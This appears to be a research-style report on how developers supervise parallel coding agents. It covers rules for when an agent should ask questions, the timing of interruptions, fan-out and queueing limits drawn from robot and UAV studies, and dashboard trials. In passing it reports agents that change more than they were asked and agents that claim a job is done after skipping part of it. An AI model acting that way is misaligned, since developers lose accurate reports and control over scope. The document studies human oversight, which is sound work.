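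An agent can also ask its questions before it starts. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents this way, with another model playing the client. The agent reads the material it is given and asks about anything unclear, such as what input the software should expect. It can't start building until it has finished asking. The client expects questions at this stage, but an agent might not think of the commission question until it was halfway through the fix.

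### How a question reaches the developer

In a terminal, the agent's question appears in the window where its session is running, and a developer looking at another window may not see it. Other tools do more to attract attention. Linear has an "awaiting input" state, Claude Code notifies the developer of blocked actions, and Groth's orchestrators produce a morning digest.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and after an interruption they struggled to remember what each session was doing. One developer who ran five or six sessions was instead "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. A status display can help developers notice questions, but it doesn't make the questions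 quicker to answer.

How long an answer takes depends a good deal on the message. "Order fix needs your input" forces the developer to reopen the session and read back through it. They could answer this one from a phone:

> I have a question about the order cancellation fix. If a customer orders 100 shares, gets 60 and cancels the rest, should they pay the full $10 commission or $6? The code has no rule for this, and the help page covers only whole orders. Unless you reply, I'll use $6. I'm working on the tests for whole orders in the meantime. Changing the fee after I finish would take about 40 minutes.

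The message identifies the job, presents the decision as a concrete case and gives the evidence the agent has found. It also explains what will happen without a reply and how much work a late change would require. A link to the relevant code would also help, because the agent may have overlooked a fee table in another file. A developer who sees only the message can't notice that, and may approve a mistake because the question is so easy to answer.

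### A rule for interrupting

Call the option that the agent would choose on its own the default. The agent should interrupt when

probability that the default is wrong × cost of finding out later > cost of interrupting.

Suppose that correcting the commission later would take 40 minutes of the developer's time, and that an interruption takes 5 minutes, including the time to get back to what they were doing. If the default has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, guessing leads to an average of 0.20 × 40 = 8 minutes of correction, so the agent should ask. At 5 percent, the average is 2 minutes, and the agent should carry on. The break-even point is 5 / 40, or 12.5 percent.

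A digest changes the calculation. Suppose a question in the noon digest takes only 2 minutes to answer, because the developer is already dealing with questions, and that undoing a wrong guess at noon takes 10 minutes because the agent hasn't built much on it. The average costs in minutes are then:

| Chance that the default is wrong | Proceed | Save for the digest | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
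| 5% | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 5 |

With these numbers, the digest takes the least time on average when the chance of error is between about 7 and 30 percent. But if the agent finishes the job before noon and a wrong guess takes the full 40 minutes to correct, holding the question with a 20 percent chance of error for the digest takes an average of 2 + 8 = 10 minutes, longer than asking at once or not asking at all.

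The 40-minute figure also applies only if someone finds the mistake in review. Suppose reviewers find 60 percent of wrong guesses, and the rest are found after release and take ten hours each to fix. A wrong guess then takes an average of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 600 = 264 minutes to fix. Even a 5 percent chance of error justifies the interruption, because the expected loss is about 13 minutes. An agent should therefore ask more readily about things that tests and reviewers are unlikely to catch.

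The rule assumes that the developer answers correctly. If they are distracted and choose the wrong option 10 percent of the time, asking takes an average of 5 + 0.10 × 40 = 9 minutes, and a 20 percent chance of error by the agent no longer justifies asking. More questions can raise the developer's error rate if people start to answer them as carelessly as they answer permission prompts.

### What happens when the agent is overconfident

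An agent has to estimate the chance that its default is wrong, and the rule fails if the estimate is too low. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions like the one about the commission. Because it estimates a 5 percent chance of error each time, it never asks, but the true chance is 20 percent and 20 of its guesses are wrong. Correcting them all takes 800 minutes, while answering all 100 questions would have taken 500. If reviewers find only 12 of the 20 errors, the other eight remain in the code.

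An underconfident agent wastes just as much time in the reverse case. If it estimates a 20 percent chance of being wrong when the true chance is 5 percent, the developer spends 500 minutes on questions to avoid 200 minutes of corrections. But the developer will notice the needless questions on the first day and can tell the agent to ask less. Overconfidence is harder to notice because the developer sees fewer interruptions and, for a while, faster work.

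An agent may also fail to notice that there is anything to decide. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Its method collects many possible questions, then tests whether the answers matter. For the commission, it would write one program that charges the full fee and another that charges part of it, and run both on the same orders. If the results consistently differ, the question is worth considering. With a limit of five questions, this method chose questions better than three others did for all four agents tested. It can show that an answer would change the program, but not how likely the default is to be wrong.

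*Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a separate classifier, rather than the model that writes the code, to decide whether a request is clear enough. If it isn't, another model asks a question before coding begins. This helps with vague requests but doesn't help with uncertainty that arises during a long run.

A team can also check its agent's estimates by having the agent record each assumption with its estimated chance of error. If the estimates are accurate, reviewers should overturn about 5 in 100 of the assumptions rated at 5 percent. If they overturn 20, the agent should ask more often. The true error rate may be even higher, since reviewers miss some wrong assumptions.

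### Experiments on the timing of interruptions

The 5 minutes in the example represent the harm an interruption does, which researchers have studied since long before coding agents existed. That harm can include a mistake in the work the person was already doing. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were going through their pre-flight checklist when an air traffic controller interrupted with new instructions. They never went back to the checklist, and they took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

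McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions, with software agents explicitly in mind. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. They also repeatedly had to match coloured shapes, which hid the game while it kept running. Each four-and-a-half-minute trial had 59 jumpers and 80 matching tasks.

| Method | When the matching task appeared | Result |
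|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arose | Most prompt, but with the most wrong matches |
| Negotiated | After a brief flash, when the player chose to open it | Most jumpers saved, but players put off the matching tasks |
| Mediated | When the software judged that the player was less busy | Neither best nor worst on any measure |
| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches between tasks, but fewest jumpers saved |

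One player, for example, saved 80 of 118 jumpers without interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with both the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled one. Across all 36 players, the four methods differed significantly on every measure. Players made more wrong matches with immediate interruptions partly because they attempted more matches. The share of attempted matches that were wrong did not differ significantly between the immediate and negotiated methods.

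*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002), a fuller account of the experiment, concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, except where small differences in response time are critical. This suggests that a coding agent should send a notification that the developer can leave until they are ready. Because they may leave it too long, the agent should state in the notification what it will do if it gets no reply.

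The experiment measured errors as well as speed, which is unusual in this field. But players couldn't pause the game, while a developer can usually pause their work. The matching tasks were also unrelated to the game, while an agent's question may concern the code the developer is looking at. Scheduled interruptions did poorly with a gap of 25 seconds in a fast game, which is little evidence of how well a digest at noon would work.

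Software can also wait for a breakpoint, a moment between two parts of a task, such as when a programmer has just finished a function. In early experiments, researchers chose breakpoints by hand. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey built a system to find them automatically. In their user study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when the system held notifications until a breakpoint than when notifications appeared immediately. The best kind of breakpoint depended on how relevant the notification was. A question about the file a developer is editing might therefore appear during a short pause, while one about another project could wait until they finish the task.

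It is less certain how well the software can tell such moments apart. Iqbal's dissertation, *A Framework for Intelligent Notification Management in Multitasking Domains*, says Oasis distinguishes three levels of breakpoint with reasonable accuracy, but the summary of the user study says its models had difficulty doing so. The summary reports less frustration and faster reactions, so it is unclear whether people also gave better answers.

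### What batches of phone notifications can teach

The best evidence on digests comes from smartphones. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. The participants lived in India, and the experiment lasted two weeks after a week of ordinary use. One group received a batch every hour and another received three a day, at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. These are some of the average ratings:

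| | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt productive (1 to 7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day made people feel more attentive, less stressed and more productive, though they worried more about missing something. Hourly batches made little difference except that people felt less interrupted. Turning notifications off removed the interruptions but raised anxiety and didn't improve attention.

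These results favour digests over no notifications at all, and perhaps a few digests a day over one an hour. But Fitz and colleagues did not correct the comparisons between groups for the many outcomes they tested, and they analysed only people who completed most of the daily surveys. Participants rated their own productivity, and nobody measured mistakes or the harm from late replies. Most phone notifications can wait until 3 p.m., but an agent's question left that long may hold up a job or lead the agent to build on a wrong guess. Participants could also open an app at any time to look for an urgent message, and developers should likewise be able to check an agent's questions before the next digest.

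### Coding assistants that speak up first

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied interruptions during programming. Its assistant, Codellaborator, used GPT-4 to offer help or edit code without being asked. Each of 18 people did three programming tasks, one with an assistant that mostly answered requests, one with a proactive assistant, and one with a proactive assistant that also showed its own cursor and could hold conversations beside particular lines of code.

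The proactive versions stepped in 398 times. People used 212 of these interventions (53 percent) and ignored or didn't notice 138 (35 percent). The other 48 (12 percent) were disruptions, in which the person turned to the assistant, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed what it had done.

Timing mattered here too. People engaged with 73 percent of interventions that followed a change of several lines and 67 percent of those that followed a run of the program. They ignored about half of the messages that appeared whenever they completed a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the work and offered more help. The assistant also treated a long pause as a sign that the programmer was free, but people were often thinking hard then. Interruptions were least welcome when people were writing code they had already planned.

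On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that waited for requests, 4.6 for the basic proactive one and 3.8 for the one with a visible cursor. The last two ratings don't differ significantly, so it's uncertain whether the cursor made the assistant less disruptive. The proactive versions reduced the time people needed to make sense of each response from about 35 seconds to 19 or 20, but people didn't finish the tasks any sooner.

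The study provides little evidence about errors. People passed all the tests in 50 of the 54 tasks, which leaves almost no room for one version to do better than another. Pu and colleagues also didn't plant faults to see who would catch them. Half of the participants came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they watched and reviewed it, and some felt they understood the code less well. An assistant that times its interventions well could therefore be pleasant to work with and still leave a person less able to spot a bad intervention.

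### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users also approved actions automatically more often, so they seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in.

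Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
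|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
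| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the extra questions on hard tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures count questions but don't show which ones prevented an error. The 32 percent of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections probably include some cases where Claude should have asked first. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode, which makes Claude more likely to continue without asking.

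The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who was watching would usually have seen a wrong guess almost at once. Asking the user matters more in the longest turns, which peaked at over 45 minutes in January 2026.

In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the most common reasons developers gave for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or had changed more than they asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command, the kind of action that permission prompts are meant to catch.

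An agent may misunderstand a request and still rate its confidence as high, so a rule based on that rating won't always produce a question. Other triggers, such as a departure from the original plan, don't need a confidence rating. Among developers who had intervened because an agent changed too much, 59 percent wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan. Software could detect some departures by comparing the files the agent edits with those listed in the plan, and ask the developer about any that aren't on the list.

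## Deciding how many agents to run at once

A developer running one agent spends much of the time waiting for it, but with ten, the agents mostly wait for the developer. Robotics researchers worked out a simple formula for how many agents one person can keep busy, but it overestimates the number because it leaves out queues and unnoticed requests.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the time a robot can be left alone and the time each intervention takes:

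fan-out = (time alone + intervention time) / intervention time = time alone / intervention time + 1.

A robot's time alone ends when its performance falls below an acceptable level. For a coding agent, it lasts from the developer's last instruction until the agent finishes, stops to ask something or goes wrong. An agent that picks the wrong file after 5 minutes may keep working for another 15, but its time alone counts as only 5 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with a robot that gets closer to its target while heading into a dead end.

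The intervention time includes much more than typing. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts, which might take this long for a coding agent:

- choosing which session to deal with next (30 seconds);
- recalling what the session was for and how far it had got (1 minute);
- reading the question or the diff and deciding what to do (3 minutes);
- writing the reply (30 seconds).

That makes 5 minutes of the developer's time per agent between runs. If runs last 20 minutes, the fan-out is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. The developer deals with one agent while the other four run, and gets back to each of them every 25 minutes, with no breaks.

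The formula doesn't account for how well the developer reviews the work. Cutting review time from 3 minutes per diff to 30 seconds would raise the fan-out to 9, even if the developer no longer caught any errors.

### Tests with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race to find ten targets in a maze. Each person had 18 simulated robots, more than they could use. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 if they could plan a way around them. That 5.1 rose to 9.1 with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 with a smaller display that made people scroll, so the number of robots a person can run depends on the interface as well as the robots.

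When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the fan-out (the number of robots a person kept moving) fell from 2.5 to 0.9 because the robots reached obstacles sooner. A faster coding agent will likewise need its next instruction sooner, so a developer may get more done with each agent but be able to run fewer at once.

The researchers had first measured how long robots could run unattended, but this overestimated how long people actually left them alone. People stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. A developer using the formula should therefore time how long they leave agents alone in their own sessions, rather than rely on how long an agent can run.

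### What happens when requests queue

Five agents would fit the supervisor's time perfectly only if they needed attention one at a time, at even intervals. In practice, two may finish within a minute of each other, and then none may finish for a quarter of an hour. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter on production systems, gives the mathematics for a similar case, in which one person repairs several machines that break down at random. The agents correspond to the machines, and interventions correspond to repairs.

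Let r be the average run time divided by the average intervention time, here 20 / 5 = 4, and let c be the number of agents. The share of time in which all the agents are running and the developer is free is

p = (rᶜ / c!) / (1 + r + r² / 2! + … + rᶜ / c!).

For five agents, this is 8.53 / 42.87, or about 20 percent, so the developer is busy 80 percent of the time. At 5 minutes per intervention, the developer completes 9.6 an hour, so each agent gets one every 31.2 minutes on average. The agent runs for 20 of those minutes, has the developer's attention for 5, and waits for the remaining 6.2.

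The table also shows what happens if interventions take 10 minutes, perhaps because the diffs are longer:

| Agents | Developer busy (5 min) | Mean wait | Interventions per hour | Developer busy (10 min) | Mean wait | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1.0 min | 4.6 | 60% | 3.3 min | 3.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 min | 6.6 | 79% | 8.0 min | 4.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 min | 8.3 | 90% | 14.2 min | 5.4 |
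| 5 | 80% | 6.2 min | 9.6 | 96% | 21.9 min | 5.8 |
| 8 | 97% | 16.3 min | 11.6 | almost 100% | 50.1 min | 6.0 |

With 5-minute interventions, going from five agents to eight raises the number of completed interventions by only 21 percent, while an agent's average wait grows from 6.2 to 16.3 minutes. About 3.2 of the five agents are running at any moment, compared with 3.9 of the eight. With 10-minute interventions, the fan-out formula gives three agents, and going from five to eight raises the number of completed interventions by less than 4 percent.

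The calculation assumes that one person handles every request and never takes a break. It also assumes that run and intervention times are independent and exponentially distributed, so most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Changing the distribution of run times would not affect the result if the average stayed the same, but waits would be shorter if all interventions took about the same time.

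The figures for eight agents are probably too optimistic. A developer with more sessions is likely to need longer to choose among them and remember what each is for, but the model keeps each intervention at 5 minutes. It also leaves out the disruption to any other work the developer is doing.

### Experiments with uncrewed aircraft

Researchers have studied the limit most closely in people supervising uncrewed aircraft. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If the same is true of developers, the table suggests a limit of four agents with 5-minute interventions and two with 10-minute ones.

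In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. The aircraft followed a plan, but people had to change it when something unexpected happened. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because nobody had noticed a problem, and 35 seconds because of queues. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting time when there were few changes of plan and 72 percent when there were many.

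Cummings and Mitchell add these delays to the formula:

fan-out = time alone / (intervention time + waiting time) + 1.

In the busier sessions, this lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was 36 percent even when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

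With the queueing times for 5-minute interventions, the revised formula gives a limit of 3.7 agents when three coding agents are running and 3.2 when four are running, so a person could supervise only three. If requests also went unnoticed for an average of 5 minutes, the limit with three running would be about 2.7, and even three would be too many.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier studies of how many vehicles one person could handle. When software helped with navigation but the operator approved each important action, the number was four or five. It reached 8 to 12 only when the vehicles navigated almost entirely by themselves or acted unless the operator objected. However, most of the studies relied on experts' opinions of whether operators were doing well enough. In a model that also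 counted fuel, delays and missed targets, the best number was two to four, and performance was clearly worse beyond about five.

More automation also made some errors harder to catch. In one study that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually right, and attacked more things that weren't targets.

One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to a group than by instructing each machine separately. Oregon State University reports field tests in which a commander deployed more than 100 vehicles by choosing a "play", as a quarterback does, and making small adjustments. Groth's orchestrators work similarly, but somebody still has to review each coding agent's output.

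### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

An aircraft that needs help may fly into danger or miss its target, while a coding agent that has asked a question can safely wait for hours. A developer who exceeds the calculated limit will therefore mostly cause delays rather than disasters. The exception is an agent that has misunderstood the job, because it keeps working instead of waiting for help.

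In other respects, supervising coding agents may be harder. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the variety of vehicles may limit people more than the number, and nearly all of the studies they compared used vehicles of one kind. A developer may switch from a database fault to a page layout to a security update, and has to remember a different part of the code each time. Agents can also interfere with each other's changes, whereas Cummings and Mitchell assumed that each aircraft worked independently.

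The biggest difference between supervising aircraft and supervising coding agents is in reviewing their work. An operator can see on a map that an aircraft has entered a danger zone, but a code fix looks finished even if it fails for partly filled orders. The aircraft experiments can therefore show when people become too busy to keep up, but not how many agents a developer can run before starting to accept work with hidden defects.

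### How many agents people say they run

The available figures on current practice are self-reports. Of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues, eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. In their normal setups, their highest counts ranged from three to eight. One developer also used a cloud service to spread small, separate issues across 20 sessions. The developers estimated that 45 percent of their coding time went to parallel sessions and 49 percent to single ones, and they often started another session while waiting for the first. All of them worked at one research organisation and regularly ran agents in parallel, so typical developers may run fewer. Their limits may also depend on the tools, since participants' peak number of supervised agents was about one higher with the researchers' dashboard.

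Symphony's engineers gave a similar range of three to five interactive sessions. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, a chief executive, describes using 5 to 20 agents to draft marketing copy, prepare sales messages and analyse data. On a good day he keeps to about six, and with 15 he is "underwater by noon". Past his limit, he forgets what an agent was doing and approves emails he hasn't really read.

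These numbers are close to what the formulas give for 20-minute runs and 5-minute interventions. But people were reporting what felt manageable, and nobody counted the errors they missed. Danjou's account suggests that careful reading may be one of the first things developers stop doing, so a developer could feel comfortable with five agents and already be reviewing too little.

### Limiting the work that awaits review

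Limiting how many agents run at once doesn't necessarily limit how many results are waiting for review. Symphony, for example, can end a run when the issue reaches "Human Review", then start an agent on another issue. Suppose five agents run continuously and each produces a result every 20 minutes. Together they produce 15 results an hour, but a developer who needs 5 minutes to review each one can review only 12. After eight hours, 24 results are waiting, which will take two more hours to review. If each review takes 10 minutes, 72 are waiting, which will take 12 hours.

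A cap prevents this if it counts every job running, waiting or under review. With a cap of four, a new job starts only when the developer has finished with an old one, so the table's row for four agents applies. A cap on waiting results alone is looser, because agents already running can still add more. Either cap may tempt a developer to approve something quickly to make room for the next job. The case for caps rests on this arithmetic, not on trials showing that people catch more errors with them.

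Jobs also need different amounts of attention, so a developer can pair one demanding task with a few routine ones. Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's demand for attention as

intervention time / (time alone + intervention time).

Suppose an agent redesigning how the trading system handles cancellations needs 10 minutes of the developer's attention after every 10 minutes of work, or 50 percent of the developer's time. An agent adding tests needs 5 minutes after every 55, or about 8 percent. The redesign and two routine jobs like adding tests would take 67 percent of the developer's time, while two redesigns would take all of it. Danjou sometimes runs only one agent when he has to think hard, because exploratory work needs a decision from him every few minutes.

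The strictest rule is to start new work only when there is nothing left to review. Suppose a developer starts three agents together, each runs for exactly 20 minutes, and each review takes 5 minutes. Under this rule, the developer gets three results every 35 minutes, whereas restarting each agent as soon as its review is done could give three every 25 minutes. Output is lower, but the developer gets 20 minutes without interruptions in each round and never has a backlog. Danjou's habit of letting a few agents finish and reviewing them together is a milder version.

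Colleagues can also share a queue, so that whoever is free takes the next request. In the model, the average wait is 6.2 minutes when two developers supervise five agents each. If they share all ten agents, it falls to 4.3 minutes because one can take requests while the other is stuck on a long review. But each developer then has to review work they didn't delegate. If this adds one minute to every intervention, the average wait rises to 6.8 minutes, longer than with separate queues.

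## Tracking several coding agents on one dashboard

A developer who stays within the fan-out formula's limit can still lose time if an agent stalls or asks a question and the developer doesn't notice. In Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft experiment, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. A dashboard is meant to prevent this by putting the state of every session on one screen. It can show the developer which session needs attention, but usually not whether the work there is correct.

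### What a dashboard has to do

Suppose a developer returns from lunch to three sessions. One is fixing the order bugs in the trading system, another is adding a spreadsheet export, and the last is updating a library. A useful dashboard does four things:

1. It detects whether each session is working, waiting for input, stalled or finished.
2. It ranks the sessions, so that the one that loses most from a delay comes first.
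3. It reminds the developer what each session was for and what the agent has done since.
4. It links to the evidence, such as the question, the diff or the test output.

Developers without a dashboard track their agents by eye. Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, and some watched the spinner in a terminal tab to tell whether an agent was still busy. They usually stepped in when a job finished or when an agent asked for clarification, hit an error, or took longer than expected, such as when a three-minute deployment was still running after ten minutes. They were most likely to miss the clarification requests and errors, where an agent can't continue without help.

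### How software detects a session's state

An agent's software can detect some states with certainty, such as when it has opened a permission prompt. It has to infer others from indirect signals, any of which can be wrong. The cases in the last column are illustrations.

| Signal | What the software infers | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process is running | The session is alive | The process has frozen |
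| New lines keep appearing in the log | The agent is working | The agent keeps retrying the same failing test |
| The log has been silent for several minutes | The agent has stalled | A long test run is proceeding normally |
| The agent's turn has ended | The job is finished | The last message contains a question |
| The agent reports that it is done | The job is finished | The agent skipped part of the job |
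| The tests pass | The change is ready for review | No test covers the fault |

A time limit for detecting stalls is always a compromise. A 5-minute limit triggers a false alert on every 12-minute test run, while a 15-minute limit means that an agent that freezes immediately wastes 15 minutes. Comparing how long each step has taken with how long it normally takes would work better, and is what the developer watching the three-minute deployment was doing.

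A dashboard does more harm by marking a stalled session as working than by marking a healthy one as stalled. A false alarm takes the developer a few seconds to check, but a stalled session marked as working gives the developer a reason not to look. Someone going through the windows one by one would eventually find the stalled session, so a dashboard that often misses stalls can be worse than none.

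### ParallelPilot and the practices behind it

From their interviews, Long and colleagues identified five practices for supervising parallel sessions, which they call PILOT:

- **Plan:** divide the work into tasks and prepare the files, limits and success criteria that each agent needs.
- **Isolate:** keep agents from changing the same code. One developer found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
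- **Log:** write down what each session has tried and decided. Seven of the 14 kept text files for this.
- **Observe:** see the state of every agent without opening each session.
- **Triage:** decide which agent needs attention first.

They then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside GitHub Copilot and supports these practices with a planner, a run-logger and an "ambient dashboard".

The developer gives the planner the code and a list of tickets. A language model looks for tasks that would change the same file and tasks that depend on another's result, then proposes which agent should do what and in which order. In the paper's example, fixing the page numbers in a ticket list and adding an export both change the same file, so the planner gives them to one agent, one after the other. Tests for a retry feature have to wait until the feature is ready. The developer can edit the plan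 before starting the sessions, each of which runs in a separate folder.

The run-logger checks Copilot's records every two seconds. It keeps a one-line status for the dashboard, a longer summary of decisions and progress, and the full log. When developers return to a session, they can start with the one-line status and open the full log if they need it.

The dashboard sorts the tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next", and updates about every 2.5 seconds. A language model checks the logs for long inactivity, errors, requests for input and completion messages. Any of the first three makes the task's card turn yellow and blink, with a line explaining why. A completion message turns the card green, but the task moves to "Done" only after the developer confirms the result. To answer a question or inspect the work, the developer clicks through to the agent's terminal.

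### What the trial of ParallelPilot measured

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from their own company. All but one considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, with six tickets and 20 minutes per project. They used Copilot with ParallelPilot for one project and Copilot alone for the other. The researchers varied which setup came first and which project it was used for.

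| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
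| Knew what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not |
| Felt in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trusted the output (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

With ParallelPilot, people completed 63 percent more tickets per minute, and 14 finished all six tickets, compared with eight without it. Anyone who finished early had no tickets left to work on, so the number of completed tickets may understate the benefit. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it, which would narrow the gap further.

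However, neither condition required participants to review code, handle pull requests or merge changes. The researchers checked that each ticket reported as complete matched a real change in the code, but they didn't measure how well people verified the work or report a count of defects. The study therefore can't show whether ParallelPilot made errors easier to notice, made them harder to notice or had no effect.

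Review would also reduce the productivity gain. Suppose each ticket needs five minutes of review after coding. On the average figures, a ticket would take about 7.4 minutes with ParallelPilot and 8.9 without, so people would complete about 20 percent more tickets per minute rather than about 60 percent more. The real figure could be higher, because developers can review one ticket while agents work on others.

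The participants' comments give some reason to worry about errors. One said they tended to keep moving forward and ask the agents fewer follow-up questions. Another, who preferred working without the tool, ended up "not thinking as hard". Two others said that in their usual workflow, they had to reconstruct what the agent was doing each time they switched sessions, which refreshed their memory of the work. ParallelPilot removed much of that effort, but it may also have reduced participants' understanding of the work. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

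### Separating the planner from the dashboard

The trial tested the whole package, including a five-minute video that introduced the five practices, so some of the improvement could have come from better planning rather than from the dashboard.

Long and colleagues compared changes in each person's ratings with changes in their results. People whose ratings of planning and isolation improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed (a correlation of 0.55) and in tickets per minute (0.62). People whose ratings of monitoring improved most tended to feel more efficient (0.62), but this improvement wasn't significantly correlated with how much they completed. This fits the idea that the planner raised output by preventing conflicts and rework, while the dashboard mainly made supervision feel easier. The evidence is weak because it comes from 16 people and the researchers didn't correct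 these results for multiple comparisons.

At most eight people finished all six tickets in both conditions. With ParallelPilot, they took 1.27 minutes less to plan and set up, and 2.17 minutes less from starting the first agent to the end. A good plan could have shortened the later phase by avoiding conflicts, as could the dashboard by revealing idle agents, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

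Participants may also have run more agents because the planner's default plan included several, rather than because the dashboard made more agents manageable. The default plan uses three agents, which is close to the average peak of 3.25.

Participants rated the dashboard most useful, at 6.88 out of 7. The planner came next at 6.63, and the logs scored 5.09. If the correlations reflect cause and effect, the dashboard was not the part that helped participants finish more tickets. A trial that gave some people only the planner and others only the dashboard could test this.

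### Finding facts in a trace with AgentGUI

A dashboard also has to help people find evidence once they have chosen a session. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested this part more directly. AgentGUI displays agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk gives the user four views of the trace:

- a feed that visually separates the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results;
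- a timeline of how long each activity took;
- a console with the commands and their output;
- a technical log for debugging.

Other tabs contain the task description and the files the agent has produced. The user can interrupt the agent with a message or change its task.

In the study, eight people answered questions about finished traces of agents that had trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. Each person read one trace in AgentGUI and another in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that produced the traces. Both viewers contained the same kinds of information. The researchers varied the order and which trace appeared in which viewer, gave people five minutes to explore each viewer, and told them where to find the relevant information.

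| | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 s | 90 s |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. The improvement in accuracy depends partly on one person who scored only 50 percent with the Hermes Dashboard. Without that score, the Hermes Dashboard's average would be about 84 percent. The result for speed is more consistent. All eight participants were faster with AgentGUI on questions about how the agent had spent its time, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can produce with eight people. This makes sense because AgentGUI has a chart of the time spent, while the Hermes Dashboard has only a timestamp on each message.

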